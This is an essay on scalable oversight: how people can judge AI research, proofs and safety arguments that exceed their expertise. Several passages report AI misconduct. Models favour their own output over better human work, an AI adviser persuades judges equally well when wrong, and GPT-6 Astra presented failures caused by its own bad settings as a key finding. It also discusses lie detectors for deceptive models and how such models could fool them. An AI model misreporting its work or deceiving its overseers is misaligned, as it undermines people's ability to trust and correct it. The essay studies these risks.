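1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes.
2. They trained a much stronger model on those labels.
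3. They trained another copy of the stronger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

If a small model scores 60%, a strong model taught by it scores 70%, and the same strong model taught with correct answers scores 80%, the strong model has recovered half the gap. When a model about as good as GPT-2 taught the far more capable GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% of the gap when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. The method did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to how companies use human ratings in training.

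A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot about the task, so the labels mainly have to show it what is being asked of it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that the gain comes from differences in the two models' knowledge. If a student is right 60% of the time and its teacher 70%, the student can reach 75% by combining their knowledge. But a student can also learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this may be a bigger danger with human teachers, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say.

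In 2026 AI agents greatly improved on these results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two people first spent seven days on existing methods, using data about which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But it made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system.

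The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that scored each one against those answers. They therefore relied on correct answers to find a method of training without them. Anthropic hopes such methods will help train AI to evaluate "fuzzier" work. No such server would exist for that work, so people would have to trust that a method that succeeded on checkable tasks still worked.

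### Every test needs a better judge

All these experiments relied on researchers knowing more than the judges. Bowman and colleagues had the exam answers, McAleese and colleagues knew where most of the bugs were, and the debate researchers knew which answer was right. At the top of a field, there may be no one with the answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) asks what people should do if a system trained with such methods seems to misbehave, since they couldn't easily tell whether the system was wrong or they had misunderstood it.

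The same difficulty arises with ordinary work when experts' time is short. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes tests of several AI judges for a dental hygiene coach. The tests could screen the judges but couldn't show whether any judge was correct. According to the study, that requires a human expert, who may also be wrong.

Mathematics now offers a partial way to test AI-assisted judges on work beyond every expert's ability, because proof checkers can settle questions that no person could. Researchers could ask mathematicians with AI assistants to judge claims that AI systems had already formally proved or disproved, then check their verdicts against the formal results. But success in mathematics wouldn't show that the same kind of help works for judging a research plan or a medical theory.

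### AI models as judges

AI systems can also replace human judges instead of helping them. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that strong models agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time. But the models tended to favour longer answers, and their verdicts could change with the order of the answers. To counter similar biases, Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments and had model judges read each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped.

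A model may also favour its own work. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of this but had too little data to be sure. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models rated their own summaries above other summaries that people considered equally good. In November 2026, Epoch AI's study of real work found that even leading models preferred their own output to better human work.

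AI judges can match experts' opinions quite well. In *The Alien Space of Science*, an AI judge and an expert agreed 68% of the time about which of two AI-written research reports was better, more often than two experts agreed with each other. The AI judge also agreed with the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs. So the AI judge may be a reasonable substitute for one of those experts, but that doesn't mean either can tell which report is better.

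Other results are less encouraging. Ding and colleagues report that the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry system, found GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell its correct results from flawed ones. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, an AI adviser that chose which answer to defend convinced AI judges just as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. Training the adviser with such a judge could reinforce its mistakes. Newer models are probably better judges than the older ones in these studies, but the work they have to judge is also harder.

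### Who judges the assistant?

People who can't judge the work without an AI assistant may not be able to judge the assistant either. A second assistant could check the first, but someone would have to check that one too.

This regress ends when a person can check the assistant's claim without help, such as a bug report with an input that makes the program fail. Such assistance can greatly raise the checking advantage. It helps less when the assistant finds nothing, because the assistant may have missed a bug.

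One way to reduce that risk is to use several independent assistants. If they disagree, people know that at least one is wrong. But AI systems learn from similar data, so they may all miss the same error. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* argues that oversight suffers when models resemble each other.

People can also test an assistant on tasks with known answers. If it makes no mistakes on 300 tasks, they can be about 95% confident that it is wrong less than 1% of the time on tasks of that kind. This is weaker evidence about the harder tasks people most need help with.

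A third option is to split the work into parts small enough for a person to judge. But someone who judges each part correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, has only a 37% chance of judging all 100 parts correctly. A person can also approve every part and miss a mistake in how they fit together. Proof checkers avoid both problems because they almost never make a mistake on a single step and they check how the steps connect. Nobody knows how to divide most other work that cleanly.

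### Human review inside automated research

People can also review AI research while it is under way. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this in 280 runs of an AI system that does social science, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In 100 runs, AI agents worked without supervision. In another 100, fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the statistics, and a person had to approve the question, the method and the finished paper. Three experts graded the results without being told which version had produced them, and found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised ones.

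In one supervised run, the system set out to measure the effect of a Chinese health insurance scheme by comparing rural and urban people. A standard test showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, so the comparison couldn't isolate the scheme's effect. The AI reviewers understated the problem at first, and a person eventually refused to approve the paper.

Because of refusals like this, the 16% figure understates how often the AI produced unsound work. The study didn't count a run as a failure if a person stopped the paper because of a flaw. Supervision roughly halved the share of runs in which graders rejected the causal reasoning, from 69% to 35%, and people seem to have stopped many of the papers that still had this problem.

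The other 80 runs tested the fixed programs and the human approvals separately and together. The failure rate was 70% with neither, 45% with only the approvals, 35% with only the programs and 20% with both. Each figure comes from just 20 runs, so there were only three fewer failures with both than with the programs alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent on each decision or whether different people would have made the same one.

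The papers were ordinary social science, which experts can judge, so the study can't show how useful human approval would be for work they can't judge. Human approval may also matter less where a score can guide the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI agents reduce ten measurable faults in models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. It suggests that the agents might not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the agents could measure whether an idea had worked, while a social scientist deciding whether a comparison is fair usually has no such measure.

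## Work that neither proof nor experiment can settle

Laboratory experiments cannot test most philosophical arguments, and the results of a thirty-year plan arrive too late to help people decide whether to adopt it. The pessimists' fourth premise, that no other arbiter takes the expert's place, is most plausible for work like this.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, people measure success with a single number, such as a score for how well a model predicts internet text. In ordinary science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing or what its results mean, but they can test their answers with more experiments or mathematics. In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue their way to a view, and they never find out whether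 it is right. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging ordinary science but a weak record of judging conceptual research, where disagreements are widespread and rarely end. AI alignment research includes both. Measuring how often a model cheats is ordinary science, but deciding which future dangers to plan for is mostly conceptual.

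This classification depends on how people can judge an idea, not on how hard it was to think of. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its predictions and its mathematics. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper the agents had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Inventing such a technique takes imagination, but Owen and Bye could use a single number to measure how far the agents fell short.

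### Untrained raters and string theory

Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance can always make up for missing expertise. He imagines a giant team of untrained online workers judging a new piece of string theory. He thinks they would be in a poor position to do so, even with the task split into small parts and AI systems debating the issues for them. Professional string theorists might be in an equally poor position to judge superhuman string theory produced by AI.

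This is a thought experiment, and Carlsmith's own plan requires less of the judges. Like Leike, he wants AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers, and the systems' work should be much easier to judge than superhuman work. But human researchers disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so whether a system matches the best of them depends on who is judging.

People can also judge work by its source. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it and how. We often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. For an AI system, researchers would have to find out whether good behaviour on work they can check carries over to work they can't. They could study this by running experiments on the system and examining its internal workings.

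Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the testable part of alignment research first. AI researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on debate and other kinds of assistance, reading models' internal workings, and catching models that deceive people. Human researchers could check these results as they check other science, then use the methods that worked best to evaluate conceptual work.

Carlsmith acknowledges that experiments on judging philosophy or futurism have no agreed answers to score judges against. Researchers could partly get around this by using old questions that have since become testable, such as some early predictions about deceptive AI. They could show judges only the arguments that existed before the evidence and see which kind of assistance leads more of them to the right answer.

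### What commenters objected to

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had found two very different figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only produce the same two figures, and somebody who trusted only measurements might decide that biology is messy and look no further for an explanation. The commenter suggested that one experiment hadn't measured what it was thought to measure, because a chemical can clear the gap between nerve cells well before any cell reabsorbs it.

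Carlsmith agreed that thinking of this explanation takes conceptual skill, but said that people could probably test it once somebody had proposed it. The commenter replied that this works only for ideas the AI proposes. When a model's review names a key idea missing from a paper, a person can usually check it, but when the review is favorable, nobody can confirm that nothing is missing.

Carlsmith answered that other fields have the same problem. A company can ask AI for a better model design and measure how well its suggestion performs, but still not know whether the AI overlooked a better one. The commenter roughly agreed. But overlooking a better design only means the company misses an improvement, while overlooking a flaw in a safety plan could cause the disaster the plan was meant to prevent.

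Another commenter explained why bad ideas last longer in philosophy than in science. In either field, a few people with good judgment may see the right answer early, from hints and indirect evidence. Scientists can then collect evidence until everyone else has to accept it, as they did with plate tectonics. Philosophers can't settle disputes this way, so people with bad ideas can rise in the profession and hire others like themselves. If this is right, conceptual fields may contain some excellent judges, but outsiders can't tell who they are.

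A third commenter compared alignment with work on making AI more capable. Companies can eventually judge capabilities work by their revenue, and they can try again if it fails. Alignment may depend on human judgment throughout and allow no second attempt. Carlsmith accepted that alignment may therefore be inherently harder to automate.

### Epoch AI grades its own kind of work

Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own staff's work show how judging works when a task requires taste but the judges are still better at it than the models. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and writing short reports. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would, and one attempt at each task without human help.

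The graders used a list of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Hong and colleagues warn that the leading models' score of 65% doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to taking over the task, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. It had already dropped the task of making basic charts because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

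No model met the employee standard in November either, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The gap between the two leaders suggests that benchmarks miss some of what makes work good, but part of the gap could be luck if this round was as small as October's.

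On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

Anyone can confirm that mistake by checking the settings. A mistake would be harder to prove if the experiment had been sound but the report had led with a dull result. No one can tell from the data alone which of ten true findings matters most, because that depends on what readers already know and what they have to decide.

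The models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for using AI to judge taste. A company that let such a model choose between drafts, or reward another model in training, would select for traits typical of AI output. "Better" means better by Epoch's standard, which is reasonable for judging work Epoch would pay for but isn't a definitive measure of good research.

Taste is easier to judge when there is other work to compare against. When Epoch asked for a graphic in its usual style, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart and a human designer made a simple one, and the difference is obvious side by side. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a larger test of this kind, in which human evaluators compare each AI's work with a paid professional's on freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. The share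 of projects on which the best AI did at least as well as the professional has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%. But the professional's version only shows evaluators what professional quality looks like, so if two AI systems both surpass it, the evaluators need another way to decide which is better.

### Solving a problem and finding a concept

When somebody solves a stated problem, the problem determines what counts as an answer. A new concept is harder to judge because much of its value comes from what people do with it later.

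In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that there is no general formula for solving fifth-degree equations like the one for quadratic equations. A few years later, Évariste Galois found a way to tell which particular equations can be solved by such a formula, by studying how their solutions can be rearranged. Siméon Denis Poisson reviewed Galois's work for the French Academy of Sciences in 1831 and reported that he couldn't follow it well enough to judge whether it was right.

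Poisson could have checked the theorem if the manuscript had been clearer. Even then, he could not have foreseen that the concept behind it, which mathematicians now call a group, would be used to classify crystals and predict new particles, because those uses depended on questions that nobody had asked yet.

If a concept immediately solves a famous problem, that is close to proof that the concept is important. The Fields medallists fear that AI will make such solutions an unreliable sign of new ideas. It is much harder to imagine a proof that a concept is unimportant, because it would have to rule out every future use.

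Later outcomes are also a less independent check here than they are for forecasts. Forecasters' opinions don't change a hurricane's path, but if experts dismiss a concept, fewer people will work on it and find uses for it, which makes the experts look right.

### A 40-page safety argument

Suppose an AI system writes a 40-page argument that a lie detector for AI models, which works on today's models, will also work on a much more capable generation. It has four parts:

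1. A theorem (6 pages) says that if lying changes a model's internal activity by at least a certain amount, the detector catches at least 99% of lies.
2. Experiments (14 pages) show that the detector worked on five successive generations of models that researchers had trained to lie.
3. An extrapolation (8 pages) argues that the next generation will be similar enough for the detector to keep working.
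4. A list (12 pages) describes seven ways the detector could fail and explains why none of them will happen.

A proof checker could confirm the theorem, but not that lying always changes a real model's activity by the required amount.

Other laboratories could repeat the experiments. But a model that lies for its own reasons may do it differently from one that researchers trained to lie. Five generations is also a short record, since a detector with only a 55% chance of working on each new generation would work on all five about 5% of the time if the results were independent. And nobody can run the experiment on the next generation until it exists.

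Waiting would provide evidence about the next generation only after the developer had decided to build it. Even then, a failure could look like a success for a long time, because a model that fools the detector produces the same readings as an honest one.

That leaves people to judge the last 20 pages and how the parts fit together. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether the lies in the experiments are the kind the theorem covers. Carlsmith considers any safety case at least partly conceptual because people have to combine different sorts of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

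If a reviewer finds an eighth way for the detector to fail, others can probably confirm that the list is incomplete. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the list is complete. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the list omits a real danger, and the reviewers would notice such an omission 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of an omission falls to 29%. If the author is cleverer and the reviewers would notice only 10% of omissions, the chance falls only to 47%.

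Researchers could estimate how often reviewers notice omissions by deleting a known danger from the list and seeing who asks about it, much as medical journals have planted errors in papers to test their reviewers. This is the kind of ordinary experiment that Carlsmith hopes will improve the evaluation of conceptual work. But researchers can delete only dangers that somebody has already thought of, so the experiment wouldn't measure how often reviewers notice new ones.

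The developer could also make the argument easier to judge by making each model only slightly more capable than the last. The argument would then depend on a smaller extrapolation, and experiments on the new model could replace some of that extrapolation before anyone builds a stronger one.

### Were there ever reliable judges?

It is partly true that fields such as philosophy and long-range strategy never had reliable judges. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about half favoured the view that the mind is physical and about a third favoured the view that it isn't. Whichever view is right, about a third or more of these experts are wrong about a central question in their field. If such a question never had thousands of qualified judges, AI can't reduce their number from thousands to none.

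But Carlsmith thinks human judgment provides some signal even in these fields, and AI could weaken that signal without making the judges any worse. Suppose half of the positions that people defend are true, and a judge approves 60% of arguments for true positions and 40% of arguments for false ones. If every position gets one argument, 60% of the approved positions are true. Now suppose an AI system writes ten arguments for every position and the judge's verdicts on them are independent. Nearly every position, true or false, gets at least one approval, so only about 50% of the positions with an approved argument are true, almost the same share as among all positions.

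The judge could better distinguish true positions from false ones by looking at all ten arguments, since true positions would average six approvals and false ones four. So it matters a lot whether people who use AI to argue for a position disclose the attempts that failed. Authors could always hide failed drafts, but writing ten serious arguments without AI took a long time.

The reply also leaves out how much depends on the verdict. Philosophers can leave a question about the mind open for centuries, but a company with a 40-page safety argument has to decide whether to build the next model. This problem isn't new, since governments have often made decisions about war or economic policy based on arguments just as hard to verify. Like a government, the company doesn't have to treat an argument it can't judge as a reason to go ahead.

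## Do people catch up with results they could not judge at first?

The number of people qualified to judge a finished proof can grow for years, because the proof stays the same while people study it. The argument that the pool of judges shrinks to nobody is based only on what people can do on the day AI's work appears. People can also improve by studying work that is better than their own. In the earlier illustration with 100,000 researchers, raising everyone's skill by half a standard deviation would increase the number able to produce work at level 3 from 135 to 621.

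People who catch up with one result become better judges only of that result and others like it. To judge each new generation of AI work when it appears, they would have to improve about as fast as AI does.

### Perelman and Mochizuki

Between November 2002 and July 2003 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted three papers, totaling 68 pages, that proved the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which three-dimensional spaces are spheres. The papers were so compressed that even specialists couldn't tell at first whether they were right. Perelman lectured on them in the United States and answered questions, and three pairs of mathematicians then spent about three years writing out the details. One pair, John Morgan and Gang Tian, needed a book of about 500 pages. Another, Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in the papers, but all of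 them could be fixed with Perelman's own methods. By 2006 many geometers could check the proof, though they could never have found it themselves.

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which relates the prime factors of two numbers to those of their sum. Few people say they follow the argument. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with Mochizuki in Kyoto and concluded that one crucial step doesn't work. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal based at his own institute published the papers in 2021, but the dispute continued.

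Perelman's readers had a head start because he used a method that Richard Hamilton had been developing since 1982 and that other geometers already knew. Mochizuki's readers had to learn a large theory he had developed himself before they could tell whether it was worth learning. Perelman was also right, which may matter because nobody can write out the missing details of a proof that has a fatal gap. A long failure to catch up is therefore some evidence against a proof.

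AI can now help readers find such gaps. On the day of the Riemann announcement in November 2026, a mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

### An AI proof that experts understood

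The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. On 6 November 2026, David Turturean posted the 60-page *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). He had found the proof using a non-public Anthropic model and a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence. Two days later, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof and was "no longer an expert on my own conjecture". He believed it because it came with a Lean certificate and other experts had already worked through it.

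Four of those experts wrote an explanation, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). One of the proof's main ideas is simple enough to illustrate with three people voting yes or no, where the majority wins. Two matching votes settle the result whatever the third person does, so they serve as a certificate for it. Under the new inequality, if small certificates are usually enough to settle the result, some single vote must matter a good deal. In this example, the inequality guarantees that at least one person could change the result at least a quarter of the time by switching sides. Each person could actually do so half the time, whenever the other two disagree.

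As far as Blanc and colleagues know, nobody had proved even this simple version of the inequality before. They also gave up some precision to make the proof easier to follow, connected each step to earlier work, and described a counterexample to a conjecture that two other researchers had hoped to use. People who had only checked the steps would have had trouble doing this. But Blanc and colleagues had help from Anthropic's public models, so it's hard to say how much they could have done alone.

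A second group had nearly reached the result themselves. In *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) say they had worked on the conjecture with ChatGPT for four months. They had ideas similar to those they eventually used, but no equivalent of Turturean's inequality. Four days after his paper appeared, they published a short proof that combined their own method with a special case of the inequality, which they proved again from scratch.

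Huffstutler and colleagues couldn't find the missing step in four months, but they recognized it and used it within days. This is good evidence against the premise that judging a piece of work takes nearly as much skill as producing it. But the case was favourable, because the proof was fairly short, several specialists had spent years on the problem, and some of them received the proof before the public did.

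Mathematicians also caught up quickly with an AI result from August 2026. Alpöge and Furman used Claude to prove that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's important zeros lie on the critical line, where all of them lie if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an improvement by Knausgård from October. In November, Ye (2026) gave another proof in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, based on two older papers, and asked whether people could have combined those papers' methods 26 years before Claude.

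### Shortening the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof is much harder to understand. Lean confirmed it within a day, but Cutts calculates that one person would need more than 13 working years just to read its 17 million lines of code at the speed of ordinary English.

Volunteers first tried to shorten the Riemann hypothesis proof code by deleting parts that the final theorem never used. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that this could remove only about 8% of the code and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6% of the code, but most of the rest built mathematical tools that the argument needed.

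Anthropic then rewrote the whole proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, some colleagues and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Reading it at Cutts's speed would take about 16 working days. They also posted a 300,000-line version, which is longer because it includes more explanation to help human readers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the compact version proves the same statements as the original and passes six checkers.

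Nobody knows how long a full explanation in ordinary mathematical language would be. Jay suggests that it might take fewer than 1,300 pages, based on scaling down the 250,000 pages that Alpöge gave for the original. But Landymore reports that Alpöge later called that number a joke and that the real figure was 60,000, which would reduce the estimate to about 310 pages. Neither estimate is reliable, because the rewritten code contains far more mathematics per line than the original.

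By early December, mathematicians could explain part of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and locates the difficulty in one estimate, which limits how large certain sums over the primes can get. Specialists understand well how the hypothesis follows from this estimate. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push the sums past the limit, so there can't be one. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there can't be one to the left either.

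They couldn't yet give a complete, readable account of why the estimate is true. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate, but reduces the estimate to thirteen other statements and doesn't fully prove any of them. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but according to the abstract, it doesn't derive the crucial arithmetic bound.

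The remaining part may take a long time. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so understanding it requires many specialties at once. Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Mathematicians can already rely on the theorem while they wait. Medical researchers with a theory of similar difficulty would have no proof checker to verify it, so they might spend those years not knowing whether it was right.

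### Learning from Go and chess programs

Go players have had longer to learn from a machine that plays better than they do. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after the program's own choice. The players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived in 2016. The players also tried more moves not seen in earlier games, and these tended to be better than the new moves of the past.

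Some of this improvement may be memorization. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 professional moves and found that players improved most in the early part of the game, where the same positions come up often. Younger players improved more than older ones. Despite these gains, the best programs still beat professionals easily.

People who learn from an AI program can also inherit its blind spots. Go professionals had been studying with superhuman programs for years when, in 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat one in 14 of 15 games. He used a trick that another program had discovered, which worked because the losing program badly misjudged large ring-shaped groups of stones.

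Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to teach people ideas drawn from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. They looked for patterns in the program's internal activity and kept those that seemed new to human chess and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the second set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

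The study had only four players, and some of the gain may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. The researchers had also thrown out patterns that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the result is little guide to how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could ever absorb. But it suggests that even some of the best players in the world can learn from a system whose reasoning they can't read directly.

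Chess and Go players also know that the AI they learn from is right, because it keeps winning. Mathematicians who study a formally verified proof have a similar assurance. Someone who studies an AI system's philosophy or long-range strategy lacks that assurance and could spend years learning its mistakes.

### Losing skill

People can also get worse at a task when AI helps them do it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel. The system highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

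The doctors may have come to rely on the system to direct their attention. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else could have caused the drop. For example, the centres recorded 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier.

An experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice and others one that gave hints prepared with teachers' help. A third group had neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but when the researchers took it away, those students scored 17% lower on an exam than students who had never had it. The version with hints raised practice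 scores by 127%. Students who had used it did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without a chatbot, so the hints largely avoided the harm but didn't produce lasting gains.

Go professionals study with a program and then have to play without it, whereas the Polish doctors had AI on the screen while they worked. If that explains the different results, mathematicians who use AI to help them understand a proof may improve, while those who let it do their reading for them may get worse. It can be hard to avoid letting AI do the reading. When the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz tried to read an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on for much of her career, she found it impossible to read without AI. She asked OpenAI's Astra what one part of the construction achieved, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

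### More results than anyone can digest

That proof was one of the results in OpenAI's release of 6 October. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the next day, said that humans had apparently understood almost none of the release so far. If each of the 372 problems took four specialists a month, which is only a guess, the total would be 124 person-years. A profession with tens of thousands of members could manage that, but most of the work would fall on the few people who know each problem well.

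They would also have to deal with the results that came next. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts about three famous problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025 and 13 in 2026, all 13 with AI. On 23 November, three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a simpler relative of the P versus NP question (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Experts had needed about three years to write out Perelman's proof, and no comparable result in their field competed for their attention during that time.

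The libraries and journals that check and preserve mathematics are already overloaded. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Lean's library, Mathlib, had around 3,000 proposed additions waiting, with more than 600 in line for review. Mathlib doesn't accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor. Lehalle says several journals have stopped considering new papers because they received so many automated submissions.

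AI can help people understand results faster as well as produce them faster. The explanation of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof and the guide to the Riemann proof both appeared quickly because their writers had AI's help. Mathematicians also don't have to understand every result, since most papers had few careful readers even before AI. But somebody has to decide which results deserve the effort, and that is hard before anyone understands them.

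### STOC's new rules

STOC, one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science, is trying to make sure that at least one person understands each paper. Its program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each person may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

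The limit makes authors choose which of their results are worth explaining, and the public list puts their reputations at risk if they choose badly. Submissions have still roughly doubled, from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences to 1,665 on the 2027 list in November. Without the limit there might have been even more.

The videos are a weaker test of understanding than they look. Harry Collins could talk about gravitational waves well enough to pass as a physicist, and an author with a script and several takes has an easier job than he did. Live questions from a specialist would be much harder to prepare for. But half an hour of questions for each of the 1,665 submissions would take specialists more than 800 hours.
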